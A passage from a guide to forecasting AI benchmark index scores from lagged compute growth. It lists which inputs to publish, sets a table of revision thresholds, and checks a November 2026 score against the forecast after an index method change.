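The whole range applies only if compute growth halves in January 2027. If compute growth doesn't slow, the central forecast without a break is 194.5 whatever the lag.

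### What to publish with the forecast

A reader in 2028 should be able to work out whether the forecast was right and, if it was wrong, which input caused the error. The forecaster should record:

- the index, its version and the date of the copy used;
- the starting score and the yearly gain;
- the compute series, how it dates each run, and which values are projections;
- the assumed compute path, with separate figures for spending and for computation per dollar;
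- the lag, the assumed response of methods, and the probability of each break;
- the exact target, including whether a model open only to selected customers counts;
- forecasts for dates along the way, and the straight-line forecast for comparison.

The version of the scores matters even over a few weeks. The example uses GPT-6 Astra's score at release, 167. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166, with Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first.

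The forecaster should also decide in advance what would justify a revision, to resist the temptation to adjust the forecast after every surprising release. The thresholds below suit this example.

| Event | Revision |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI changes the index method | Recalculate the starting score and yearly gain, and keep the other inputs |
| Compute at the leading developers is still growing at the old rate in mid-2027 | Move the slowdown later. Each month adds about 0.6 points to the July 2028 forecast if the lag is shorter than 18 months and methods slow with compute |
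| Computation per dollar stops improving | Recalculate compute growth from the same spending |
| Scores miss the forecast by more than 4 points in two successive quarters, on one version of the index | Look for a break, and estimate the jump and the change of slope separately |
| A leading developer delays training or release by three months or more | Lengthen the lag for that developer's next model |
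| Developers show that AI is speeding up research while compute slows | Give more weight to methods that keep improving |

Orders can give earlier warning than spending. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's filing refers to capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A drop in new orders at the end of 2026 would therefore show up in available compute around the first half of 2028, and in scores after that.

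One of these rules already applies. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, while the example forecasts about 169.5 for that month at every lag. The miss of 4.5 points is over the threshold, but only for one quarter. Epoch AI also switched to its Bayesian version of the index on 4 November, so the start should be recalculated first. In the latest data, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is a sixth wider than before. If the scale above GPT-5 had stretched by the same amount, the September start would be about 170, the November forecast about 173, and the miss only about 1 point. The scale above GPT-5 could just as easily have stretched by a different amount, so the forecaster needs Astra's score on the new version before changing anything else.

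Each revision should appear beside the earlier forecasts. If a forecaster overwrites the old numbers, only the forecasts made shortly before the outcome remain, and nobody can tell from those whether lagged compute helped.
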